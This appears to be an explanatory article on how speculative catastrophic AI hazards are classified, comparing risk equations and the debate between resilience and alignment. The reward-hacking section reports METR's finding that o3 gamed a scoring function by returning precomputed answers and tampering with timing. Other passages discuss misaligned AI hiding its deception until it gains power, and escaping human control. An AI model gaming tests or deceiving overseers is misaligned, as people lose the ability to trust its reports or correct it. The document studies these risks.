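# Speculative catastrophic hazards from AI: how they are classified, and how risk is divided into hazard, exposure and vulnerability

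## Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the risk equation

Speculative hazards from artificial intelligence (AI) are ways that advanced systems could do large-scale harm. Researchers anticipated these hazards by argument before anyone observed them. Examples include AI-designed weapons, systems that deceive the people overseeing them, and systems that seek power. Some could lead to a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large-scale harm such as a million deaths, or to an existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, including by extinction. Several research groups have published lists of such hazards, but how much harm each hazard would do also depends on whom it reaches and how well they withstand it. Some of these groups therefore divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as is done in the study of natural disasters.

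A hazard is a potential source of harm. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach people, property or systems. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage once it reaches them. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published as a paper in 2018) applies these terms to existential risk and illustrates them with an earthquake. A major earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard but not a risk. It becomes a risk only if there are buildings and institutions in the earthquake zone (exposure) that can give way in a quake of that size (vulnerability).

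*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for machine-learning researchers, illustrates hazard, exposure and vulnerability with leaks from a chemical plant. Switching to less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building the plant far from towns reduces exposure, and giving the workers protective clothing reduces vulnerability. The paper also defines a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, so a saboteur is a threat but a corroded valve is only a hazard.

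The boundaries between the terms depend on what the analyst chooses as the hazard. For car crashes, Hendrycks and Mazeika treat speed as the hazard and count driving on safer roads as reducing exposure. In *Risk Decomposition*, a set of textbook review questions on AI safety, the hazard is an icy road, so gritting the road reduces the hazard and driving on it less often reduces exposure.

The United Nations uses this division in its official terminology. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines disaster risk as the potential loss of life, injury or damage to assets in a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) covers social and economic conditions as well as physical ones, so poverty can count alongside weak walls. PreventionWeb's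 *Understanding disaster risk*, part of a UN website, defines exposure more literally, as the situation of people, housing and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. A hazard that travels through software mostly lacks the mappable boundaries of an earthquake zone, so in the AI literature exposure has to mean, more loosely, whatever the hazard can reach.

The word "function" commits UNDRR to no particular arithmetic. PreventionWeb goes a step further and calls disaster risk the product of the three components, which gives the risk equation:

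Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

### An invented example

Suppose that criminals using AI tools launch 2 attack campaigns a year against hospitals, that each campaign can reach 40 hospitals, and that each hospital reached has a 0.25 chance of disruption. All three figures are made up. Then

2 campaigns a year × 40 hospitals × 0.25 = 20 disruptions a year.

Police work that halves the number of campaigns cuts the total to 10 disruptions a year. Taking half the hospitals out of the attackers' reach has the same effect, and so does halving the chance of disruption with better-maintained software. Doing all three cuts the total to 2.5, and reducing any one factor to zero cuts it to zero.

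The choice between these measures depends on their cost and on who is able to act, not on the arithmetic. Dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability is useful because it identifies more ways to reduce it. A hospital manager who can do nothing about criminals abroad can still do something about the hospital's exposure and vulnerability.

### Likelihood, severity and scenarios

Safety engineers more often define risk with two terms, likelihood and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based, and applies it to AI. When engineers multiply the two terms, the result has a unit, such as euros per year when a probability per year is multiplied by damage in euros (TU Delft, *Definition of Risk*).

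The two definitions divide the same risk differently. In the hospital example, likelihood depends partly on the number of campaigns and partly on the 0.25, while severity depends mostly on the 40, since a campaign is larger when it can reach more hospitals. The two-term definition is enough for comparing risks, but the three-term one is more useful for finding where to intervene.

A more general definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

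R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, and a hazard as the same set without the probabilities. They called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match.

Suppose all 40 hospitals run the same software, so that a campaign disrupts either all of them (with a probability of 0.25) or none. The average is still 20 disruptions a year, but about 56% of years have no disruptions, 38% have 40 and 6% have 80. A health service that planned for 20 would be wrong every year. The average doesn't show this variation, which is a serious objection to any formula that produces a single number for catastrophic risks, where the whole concern is the rare bad year.

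Kaplan and Garrick also dealt with scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an assessment of nuclear power plants, had complained that every list of accidents is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for everything not on the list and asking what probability to assign it, given that nothing in it has happened yet. The absence of past events is weaker evidence for speculative AI hazards, because most of the listed scenarios have not happened at scale either.

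### What the multiplication sign means

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the risk equation in a looser sense than the hospital sum. They call it notional and add that "×" "merely indicates interaction". Their hazard term covers both severity and prevalence, that is, how bad the hazard is and how common, and they give no rule for combining the two. Probability is not one of the three factors. It comes in afterwards, when an analyst wants a total across several hazards and weights the risk from each by the probability of that hazard:

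Expected risk = sum over all hazards of (probability of the hazard × risk from the hazard)

In the hospital example, the prevalence is 2 campaigns a year, and severity can be left out because every disruption counts the same. Suppose that AI tools good enough for such campaigns have only a one-in-ten chance of existing next year. The expected risk is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 disruptions. The weight of 0.1 is the probability that the hazard will exist at all, while the prevalence is how often it occurs if it does exist. An analyst who confuses the two will count likelihood twice. Most of the disagreement about speculative hazards is about the weight.

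Kaplan and Garrick used notional equations to separate ideas. They wrote "risk = uncertainty + damage", which was not a sum anyone could calculate, and also expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, for example, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a large liner. When they wanted to calculate risk, they used triplets instead. If the risk equation is also read as notional, it shows whether risk rises or falls when one factor changes, but it does not give an amount. Multiplying real estimates raises further difficulties.

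### Ability to cope, and infinite risk

Harm also depends on what people do once it has begun. UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) has the term coping capacity for the ability of people, organisations and systems to manage adverse conditions, risk or disasters with the skills and resources they have. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "ability to cope" and divide by it:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

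Suppose a disruption at a hospital lasts ten days if staff have never practised recovery and five if they have. With 20 disruptions a year in both cases, practice cuts the annual loss from 200 hospital-days to 100. Scoring the ability to cope as 1 without practice and 2 with it gives the same result.

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the ability to cope, the divisor in the equation, may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. They add that existential risks are permanent by definition, so the equation shows that the risk of such events is "limitlessly great".

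This conclusion does not hold, because division by zero has no value. The formula shows at most that risk grows without bound as the ability to cope approaches zero. Treating the result as infinite would also give every existential risk the same score. If an asteroid strike had a one-in-a-million chance this century and an AI takeover had a one-in-ten chance (both figures are invented), both risks would be infinite, since any positive probability times infinity is infinity. Halving the exposure would not change the result. A researcher would want the formula to help rank and reduce existential risks, but it could no longer rank them or reflect the benefit of a measure that makes one less likely. The inference also takes the division literally, although the multiplication sign in the same equation was only meant to indicate interaction.

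Setting coping capacity to zero also overlooks the time before a catastrophe becomes permanent. Between the first signs that a system is out of control and the point of no return, there may be hours or years in which people can still shut it down. UNDRR counts this sort of management during a disaster as coping capacity. If engineers regain control within a week, no existential catastrophe has taken place, so the ability to cope has lowered the probability of one.

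That suggests multiplying by the chance that recovery fails instead of dividing by the ability to cope. When recovery is impossible, this chance is 1, so the risk is not reduced but remains finite. Existential risks can then be compared again, because they differ in probability.

### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika in fact compare existential risks by probability themselves, using a scale called nines of reliability. If p is the probability that things go well, the number of nines is

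k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

At 99% reliability the chance of failure is 0.01, or 10⁻², so k, the number of nines, is 2. At 99.9% it is 0.001, or 10⁻³, so k = 3. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points of reliability but removes nine failures out of ten. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed the same scale for everyday dangers in *Nines of safety* (2021). He pointed out that success rates of 98% and 99% differ by 0.3 nines, while 50% and 51% differ by 0.01.

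A count of nines means little without a period and a population. By Tao's conversion, a yearly figure is about 2.6 nines lower than a daily one, so a system with five nines a day has roughly 2.4 a year. A safeguard that stops 90% of the remaining failures adds one nine. Both rules assume that failures are independent, so a second safeguard adds nothing if the trick that defeats the first also defeats it.

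Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that each nine added on this scale makes permanent failure ten times less probable and civilisation's average lifetime ten times longer, so the returns to extra nines do not diminish steeply. The lower probability per period follows from the definition of a nine, but the longer lifetime depends on an assumption that they state and call simplistic. They assume that existential catastrophe follows a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. The average wait for a catastrophe is then 100 years if the chance each year is 1%, and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%.

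A constant rate poorly describes a technology that changes every few months. Independence is also doubtful. Tao imagines a workforce in which trained people never fail at a task and untrained people always do. Picking a worker at random carries some risk, but having that worker repeat the task a hundred times adds none. An AI model with a hidden flaw could resemble the untrained worker, with every copy failing in the same situation. The average wait would then be of little use in predicting when a failure will occur.

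The claim also holds only if no other hazard matters. Suppose two hazards each carry a 1% yearly chance of ending civilisation. The average wait until one of them does so is about 50 years. Adding a nine of safety against one hazard, which cuts its yearly chance to 0.1%, lengthens the wait to about 91 years, less than double.

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which can apply to something that happens once. In a forum thread on *Nines of safety*, one commenter objected that probabilities make sense for repeated events and that existential risk is not one. Given Kaplan and Garrick's distinction, this is too strong as a general point, but it does count against the lifetime claim, which treats a belief about one event as if it were the rate of a recurring one.

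Safety engineers also have reservations about nines of reliability. The first lesson that *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 with every part working as designed, because the sensors registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and the software cut the engines.

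The other reservation is that nines may be hard to measure for AI systems. They are familiar from site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping online services running, where staff can count failures in their logs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the novel and nondeterministic failures of AI-based systems cannot be quantified this way. Even where failures can be counted, supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and no further trials could follow an existential catastrophe.

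## A 2018 typology of vulnerabilities and exposures

*Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the source of the earthquake example, mainly criticizes how researchers study existential risk. Liu and colleagues argue that the field had come to treat existential risk as a matter of hazards. The 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, one of the field's leading reference books, was a catalogue of hazards. Researchers looked for a single event, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, that could end humanity through a short, direct chain of causes. If they considered vulnerability and exposure, they usually did so in relation to an event they had already picked.

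On this argument, a narrow view of the problem leads to remedies that may each deal with only one hazard, such as better vaccine production or subsidies for technical AI safety research. A government with little political will could adopt one of these and skip the slower reforms that would make society less fragile. Liu and colleagues call the result "symbolic" safety. Humanity might avert a nuclear war and still succumb to social strife or the collapse of ecosystems decades later.

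These slower routes are the "boring apocalypses" of the title. Liu and colleagues describe them by moving the word "existential" from one term of the risk equation to another:

Existential risk = Existential hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

Existential risk = Hazard × Existential vulnerability × Exposure

Existential risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Existential exposure

An existential hazard is large enough to end humanity by itself. When the vulnerability or exposure is existential, a minor hazard is enough, because the society it strikes is already fragile or exposed to it in too many places. Some hazard is still needed to trigger the damage.

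The evidence for this is that some past civilisations fell after small shocks. Those collapses were limited, and humanity survived them. Liu and colleagues answer that formerly isolated civilisations have now merged, so the next collapse could be global. That makes a worldwide collapse more credible, but such a collapse would not necessarily cause extinction. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, part of a literature review on societal collapse, summarises a 2025 paper by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh that partly supports the argument. ÓhÉigeartaigh found human extinction hard to bring about, because most disasters would leave some region habitable, but was more worried about cascading failures of power and food supplies than about any single disaster.

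### Four types of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them, and they match three of the four types to concepts from law.

Ontological vulnerability comes with being human. People need a near-constant supply of food, water and air, so a long volcanic winter could kill them where hardier species would survive. Legislators can do little about this, and the category mainly serves to set such cases aside.

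Passive vulnerability corresponds to omission, the failure to act. For example, the world has no warning system for supervolcanoes. Active vulnerability corresponds to negligence, acting without enough care to prevent foreseeable harm. An example is a future project to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, which could cause serious harm if the spraying were interrupted. Intentional vulnerability is a weakness that someone keeps on purpose. For example, an intelligence agency might find a flaw in the software that runs power stations and leave it unrepaired, hoping to use it against a rival state.

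Passive and active vulnerabilities can each be built, institutional or cultural. Built vulnerabilities lie in technology and infrastructure, institutional ones come from poor leadership, and cultural ones come from the public's habits and beliefs.

| | Passive (omission) | Active (negligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Built | No asteroid defence programme, although the technology exists | Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws in very widely used computer chips |
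| Institutional | No effective global coordination on identifying existential risks | Perverse incentives that block action on risks already known |
| Cultural | A public that dismisses disaster scenarios as science fiction | Distrust of the authorities that undermines disaster response |

Liu and colleagues admit that the line between passive and active is thin for institutions. The legal parallel is still useful because it directs attention to people who could have acted differently, but it is incomplete. Courts generally hold someone liable for an omission only if that person had a duty to act, and the typology does not specify who has a duty to defend the world against asteroids.

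The typology is also unclear about where law can help most. Liu and colleagues write that governance becomes more relevant as vulnerabilities go from ontological to passive, then active, then intentional. Yet states keep software flaws secret in order to use them, so the people who would have to change the rules are the ones who benefit. Later in the article, Liu and colleagues set aside both intentional and ontological vulnerabilities so that limited resources can go to more tractable problems, which seems the sounder judgement.

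### Four types of exposure

The types of exposure roughly mirror the types of vulnerability. Ontological exposure comes from living on Earth, within reach of asteroids and supervolcanoes. Indirect exposure is a by-product of arrangements people made for other purposes, such as the burning of fossil fuels that causes extreme climate change. Direct exposure follows more immediately from what people do. For instance, a few enthusiasts who broadcast messages to possible alien civilisations could expose everyone else to a hostile reply. Intentional exposure includes exposure to the nuclear weapons that states keep for deterrence.

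Liu and colleagues also distinguish society's exposure from nature's. Overfishing, for example, does most people little direct harm in the short run, but it reduces what the natural environment can support later.

Liu and colleagues' most concrete example of intentional exposure is New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding and gave residents incentives to return, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better flood defences. People accept exposure for the sake of culture, history or income, and Liu and colleagues suggest that whole societies do the same with larger risks.

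Some items fall under more than one term. Nuclear forces appear as both an intentional vulnerability and an intentional exposure. A physics experiment that goes disastrously wrong is an extreme hazard in one passage and an exposure in another, where the reason given is that people decide to run it. By that reasoning, almost every technological hazard would count as an exposure.

### Where AI fits

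AI is the article's main example of what a focus on hazards leaves out. In 2018, most research on existential risk from AI was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and how to keep its goals aligned with human ones. Liu and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could be enough to cause a catastrophe but deny that a catastrophe would require one.

They give the example of surveillance with much weaker AI. It could lower one existential risk by helping governments catch someone who is engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools to find and repress opponents. The tools could also upset the deterrence that keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another, if they revealed the position of nuclear forces that a country had thought secure. The effect on total risk depends on who has the technology and on other circumstances.

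Other trends would not be catastrophic by themselves, such as job losses from automation, widespread automated cyberattacks, and propaganda spread by computer. Liu and colleagues suggest that these could make the public anxious about technology and distrustful of regulators. Governments might respond with rushed and counterproductive rules at home, while relations between states deteriorate. States would then be less able to cooperate on AI, engineered pathogens or climate change. In the risk equation, AI would be raising the world's vulnerability to hazards unrelated to AI. They present this sequence as a possibility and do not estimate how likely any step is.

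Unusually, the article puts AI under all three terms, whereas most frameworks, including that of Hendrycks and Mazeika, treat misaligned AI as a hazard. "Misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" appears in the table of vulnerabilities as an intentional vulnerability, next to secret software flaws. The table of exposures lists AI as an indirect exposure of society, a side effect of arrangements made for other purposes. Elsewhere, the article includes AI among the technologies that "pose existential hazards".

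"Intentional" is the hardest of these labels to defend, because a misaligned system is one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The label makes more sense if it covers dangers that people knowingly accept, as in a neighbouring entry in the table. Some nuclear powers plan to launch missiles as soon as their sensors report an incoming attack. This makes an accidental war more likely, but governments accept the danger because readiness strengthens deterrence. AI developers could likewise accept a known chance of misalignment in return for profit or strategic advantage. A lawyer would probably call that recklessness, but the typology has no separate type for it.

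The label matters because it suggests who should act. If misaligned AI is a hazard, the obvious remedy is for engineers to build a different system, whereas a vulnerability that society maintains may call for changes to the laws and incentives under which companies build AI. According to Existential Crunch, researchers for a 2023 UNDRR report examined 302 hazards and picked ten that could escalate into global catastrophes when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. The ten did not include AI, which the report treated, along with climate change, as a driver that cuts across many hazards. That description fits the surveillance example better than "hazard", "vulnerability" or "exposure" alone.

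### Hazards or resilience

Liu and colleagues concede that some hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and that the only useful response is to prevent the hazard. Their examples are a physics accident that makes this part of space uninhabitable and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. They do not put AI in this group. Whether it belongs there is the main question when applying their argument to AI, and two groups of researchers have since given opposite answers.

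The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a widely read essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when it improves quickly. They use "resilience" to mean keeping shocks from causing harm and limiting the harm that does occur, so the term covers both vulnerability and the ability to cope.

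Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences should stand between the AI model and its possible victims. If a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, the model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password). A model that refused all such requests would be useless for honest work. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kinds of defence, such as hardened infrastructure, to protect against misaligned AI too.

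They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that training costs keep falling. They also argue that such policies would leave many applications dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect all of them, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. In terms of the risk equation, nonproliferation lowers the hazard but increases vulnerability.

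Hendrycks and Mazeika, by contrast, remark that the ability to cope may be zero once people lose control of a strong AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gives reasons to think this. The group argues that ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders know which programs are on their side, the law remains in force whatever the attackers do, and attackers devote far less effort to any one victim than a state would. A good password, for example, stops a petty criminal but not a determined intelligence service. The group argues that none of these conditions would hold against a hostile superintelligence. It therefore puts alignment first, to keep the system from trying to attack.

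The earthquake analogy is misleading here because a capable adversary, unlike an earthquake, looks for the weakest building. A misaligned AI with that ability would be a threat in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense, like a saboteur in a chemical plant. It could also increase its reach by copying itself or breaking into more systems. The terms of the equation would then depend on one another, and strengthening nine defences out of ten might achieve little because the AI could attack the tenth.

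Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have AI as well. Software companies can use it to find flaws before attackers do and fix them, and developers can examine the internals of a model they suspect of deception. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also admitted that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

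### What each side must assume

The case for resilience depends most on the assumption that no AI system will be much more capable than people using AI. If that holds, attackers and defenders stay roughly matched. Narayanan and Kapoor must also assume that dangerous behaviour will show up in low-stakes uses before anyone gives the system serious power. A system that behaves well until it has that power would not be caught this way. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, which it may be, but only while people can still detect it. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, one of the areas where a failure could do the most damage.

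Resilience also has to exist before the shock arrives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI, and *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) was still arguing for putting resilience at the core of national AI strategy.

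The opposing case requires more assumptions. Someone must build AI far more capable than humans, its goals must conflict with human interests, and it must gain enough power to make recovery impossible before people stop it. Those who would put hazards first must also assume that work on the hazard can succeed. If alignment research fails, or if thieves steal a restricted model, a society that has neglected its other defences has little protection left.

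Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could resolve the uncertainty. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled whether it would. They say the risk of nuclear war is different because more observation would not remove the uncertainty. AI Futures Project finds the distinction incoherent, since unknown facts could be decisive for nuclear war too. It adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because predicting one still required assumptions. The example is a fair warning against waiting for proof, but it doesn't show that the assumptions about AI are correct.

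The two sides are closer on what to do now. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Keeping AI out of such systems reduces exposure, which gets the least attention in the dispute. They still disagreed about strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* side expects every control except alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if anyone develops and deploys such a system within a decade. Narayanan repeated the condition in *What will be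 left for us to work on?* (2026), saying that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI systems begin to improve themselves.

Most resilience measures, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, help no matter who is right, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out. The conflict is over measures such as releasing powerful models openly. These give defenders better tools and prevent dependence on a few companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously, with readiness to change course.

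How to divide effort between reducing hazards and building resilience depends on how much of the risk comes from events that people could withstand. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted attacks carry a 4% chance of catastrophe, loss of control carries a 1% chance, and the two never coincide. Better defences that halve only the danger from attacks cut the total from 5% to 3%, while alignment research that halves only the danger from loss of control cuts it to 4.5%. If the two probabilities were swapped, the alignment research would cut the total to 3% and the defences would cut it to 4.5%. Loss of control would deserve more weight than its probability alone would give it if it were permanent and the damage from attacks were not.

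## Eight speculative hazards in a 2022 guide for AI researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe speculative hazards from AI in the 2022 guide that contains their risk equation. They wrote the guide because many researchers worked on AI safety to reduce existential risk but, in their view, lacked a grounded way to discuss it. The guide applies methods from older safety-critical industries to AI and considers how research done now can affect systems that do not exist yet.

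An appendix to the guide describes eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" (a failure mode is a way a system might fail). Hendrycks and Mazeika present them as ideas already common in discussions of existential risk. In 2022, most of the support for them came from arguments and small experiments. Researchers have since observed milder versions of several.

### Weaponization

Weaponization is the use of AI to cause destruction. The country with the most capable AI could gain a strategic advantage, so its rivals may find it hard not to build AI weapons too. An accident in an automated retaliation system could then start a major war. Even if the great powers agreed not to build such weapons and engineers solved alignment, individuals could still misuse AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that one malevolent person may be enough to cause destruction, and that a thief can copy a stolen AI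 system, unlike a stolen warhead.

The guide's appendix wrongly credits AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, with discovering new chemical weapons. The study it cites, Urbina and colleagues (2022), used a different model, built for drug discovery. The main text cites the same study with the more accurate phrase "ML-based drug discovery" (ML is machine learning).

The clearest recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. In November 2026 officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, in a post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers use software that lets an AI model search a target's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them in quick succession. Security teams originally developed such software to test their own defences. Johnson (2026) reports in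 *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference about an attacker who asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without telling it how. The model found and exploited a flaw within ninety minutes.

These attacks are still far from catastrophic. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), officials stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier. In the risk equation, AI has made the hazard more prevalent without making each attack much more severe, and the vulnerability comes from software the victims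 have neglected. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years. If this forecast is right, those attacks could be much more severe.

### Enfeeblement and eroded epistemics

Enfeeblement is the loss of human ability as people hand more work to machines. Organisations may choose to give AI control because it is faster and cheaper, and because their competitors are doing the same. People who lose their jobs may struggle to find new ones, and others have less reason to learn. At the extreme, Hendrycks and Mazeika write, humanity can no longer govern itself and depends completely on machines. This could happen without any machine malfunctioning.

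The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 endoscopists in Poland, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats this as a signal, not a demonstrated effect, because other things may also have changed between the two periods.

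A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures at first, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced ones improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but the researchers found no significant gain after the AI was removed.

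The Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest loss. For experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish result amounts to odds about 27% lower, just outside that range, but the two studies counted different growths.

Even the Polish result concerns a single skill, and losing that skill harms patients mainly when the AI is absent or wrong. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI assistance raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Another trial in the review is closer to the mechanism in the guide, because its results would give a hospital that cared only about scores a reason to leave the doctor out. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without it.

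Eroded epistemics is the guide's term for a decline in people's ability to reason and to agree on facts. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected AI to produce disinformation customised for each person and arguments persuasive enough to inflame crowds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with 76,977 UK participants in total, to measure how far conversations with 19 language models shifted opinions on 707 political issues.

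Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the argument to the person, the feature that worried Hendrycks and Mazeika, added less than one percentage point to the shift in opinion. Models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

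That loss of accuracy is the result most relevant to eroded epistemics, since changing one's mind after hearing a sound argument is not erosion. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics, whereas most voters can end the chat. The experiments show that a model can shift opinions on single issues, which is a much smaller effect than destroying a society's ability to make decisions.

### Proxy misspecification

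A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people actually want. Video sites have used watch time as a proxy for how much viewers value a video, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that such objectives have led some people into conspiracy theories. AI systems that pursue goals need measurable objectives, so by default their developers may give them simplified proxies. A powerful enough system could cause a catastrophe by pursuing its proxy to an extreme.

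A simple model shows why the extreme matters. Suppose that an option's score M is its true value V plus an error E:

M = V + E

If true value V and error E are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally spread out, then an option with score M has an expected true value of M/2. Half of a high score is error on average, but choosing the highest score is still worthwhile. If huge errors are much more common than huge true values, the very highest scores consist almost entirely of error. A weak system that compares ten options may then still choose a good one by using the proxy, while a strong system that searches billions finds one with a very high score and little value.

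METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found many cases of models exploiting how a task was scored instead of doing the task, and described them in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 did this in 30.4% of 128 runs on AI research tasks but in only 0.7% of runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested this might be because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. It instead found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

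When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time. A better description of the task might not have helped, because o3 could already identify the behaviour as unwanted. The harm was limited to a false score, which METR noticed. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to cheat where it had much more power and people noticed too late.

### Value lock-in

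Value lock-in would occur if AI helped to fix one group's values for the long term. Hendrycks and Mazeika report the argument that the rising cost of computing power and data could leave fewer and fewer groups in control of the most powerful systems. A regime that had these systems could enforce narrow values through surveillance and censorship, and people who depended on the regime would struggle to overthrow it. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator, if groups ended up in a bad arrangement that none of them could leave.

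The guide suggests that many groups working together may arrive at better goals than one group would, and cites jury theorems in support. In the simplest of these, each voter is more likely than not to be right. If each has a 60% chance, a majority of three voters is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer and that voters judge independently. Both assumptions are doubtful when the question is what to value. A better reason to avoid locking in values is that a society that can still change its values can correct its mistakes.

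Evidence on value lock-in is thin, and a few years of data could hardly show that values will stay fixed for generations. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models learn people's beliefs and reinforce them by repeating them back. Looking for an early sign of lock-in, they examined records of conversations with GPT models and found that the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower. But a new version may also attract different users with different questions, and less variety in chat records doesn't show that values have become impossible to change.

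The idea that AI will become concentrated in a few hands is also in tension with weaponization, because individuals can misuse AI on a large scale if access is wide, while a regime can use it to lock in values if access is narrow. The NCSC officials say attackers now use "cheap, capable open models", which is evidence of wide access. Both hazards could still coexist if a few organisations kept the best models while weaker ones spread. Restricting access would then reduce the danger from individuals but increase the danger of lock-in.

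### Emergent functionality

Emergent functionality means capabilities or goals that appear in an AI system and that its designers did not anticipate. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that developers may discover a dangerous capability only after releasing the system, when the effects may be irreversible.

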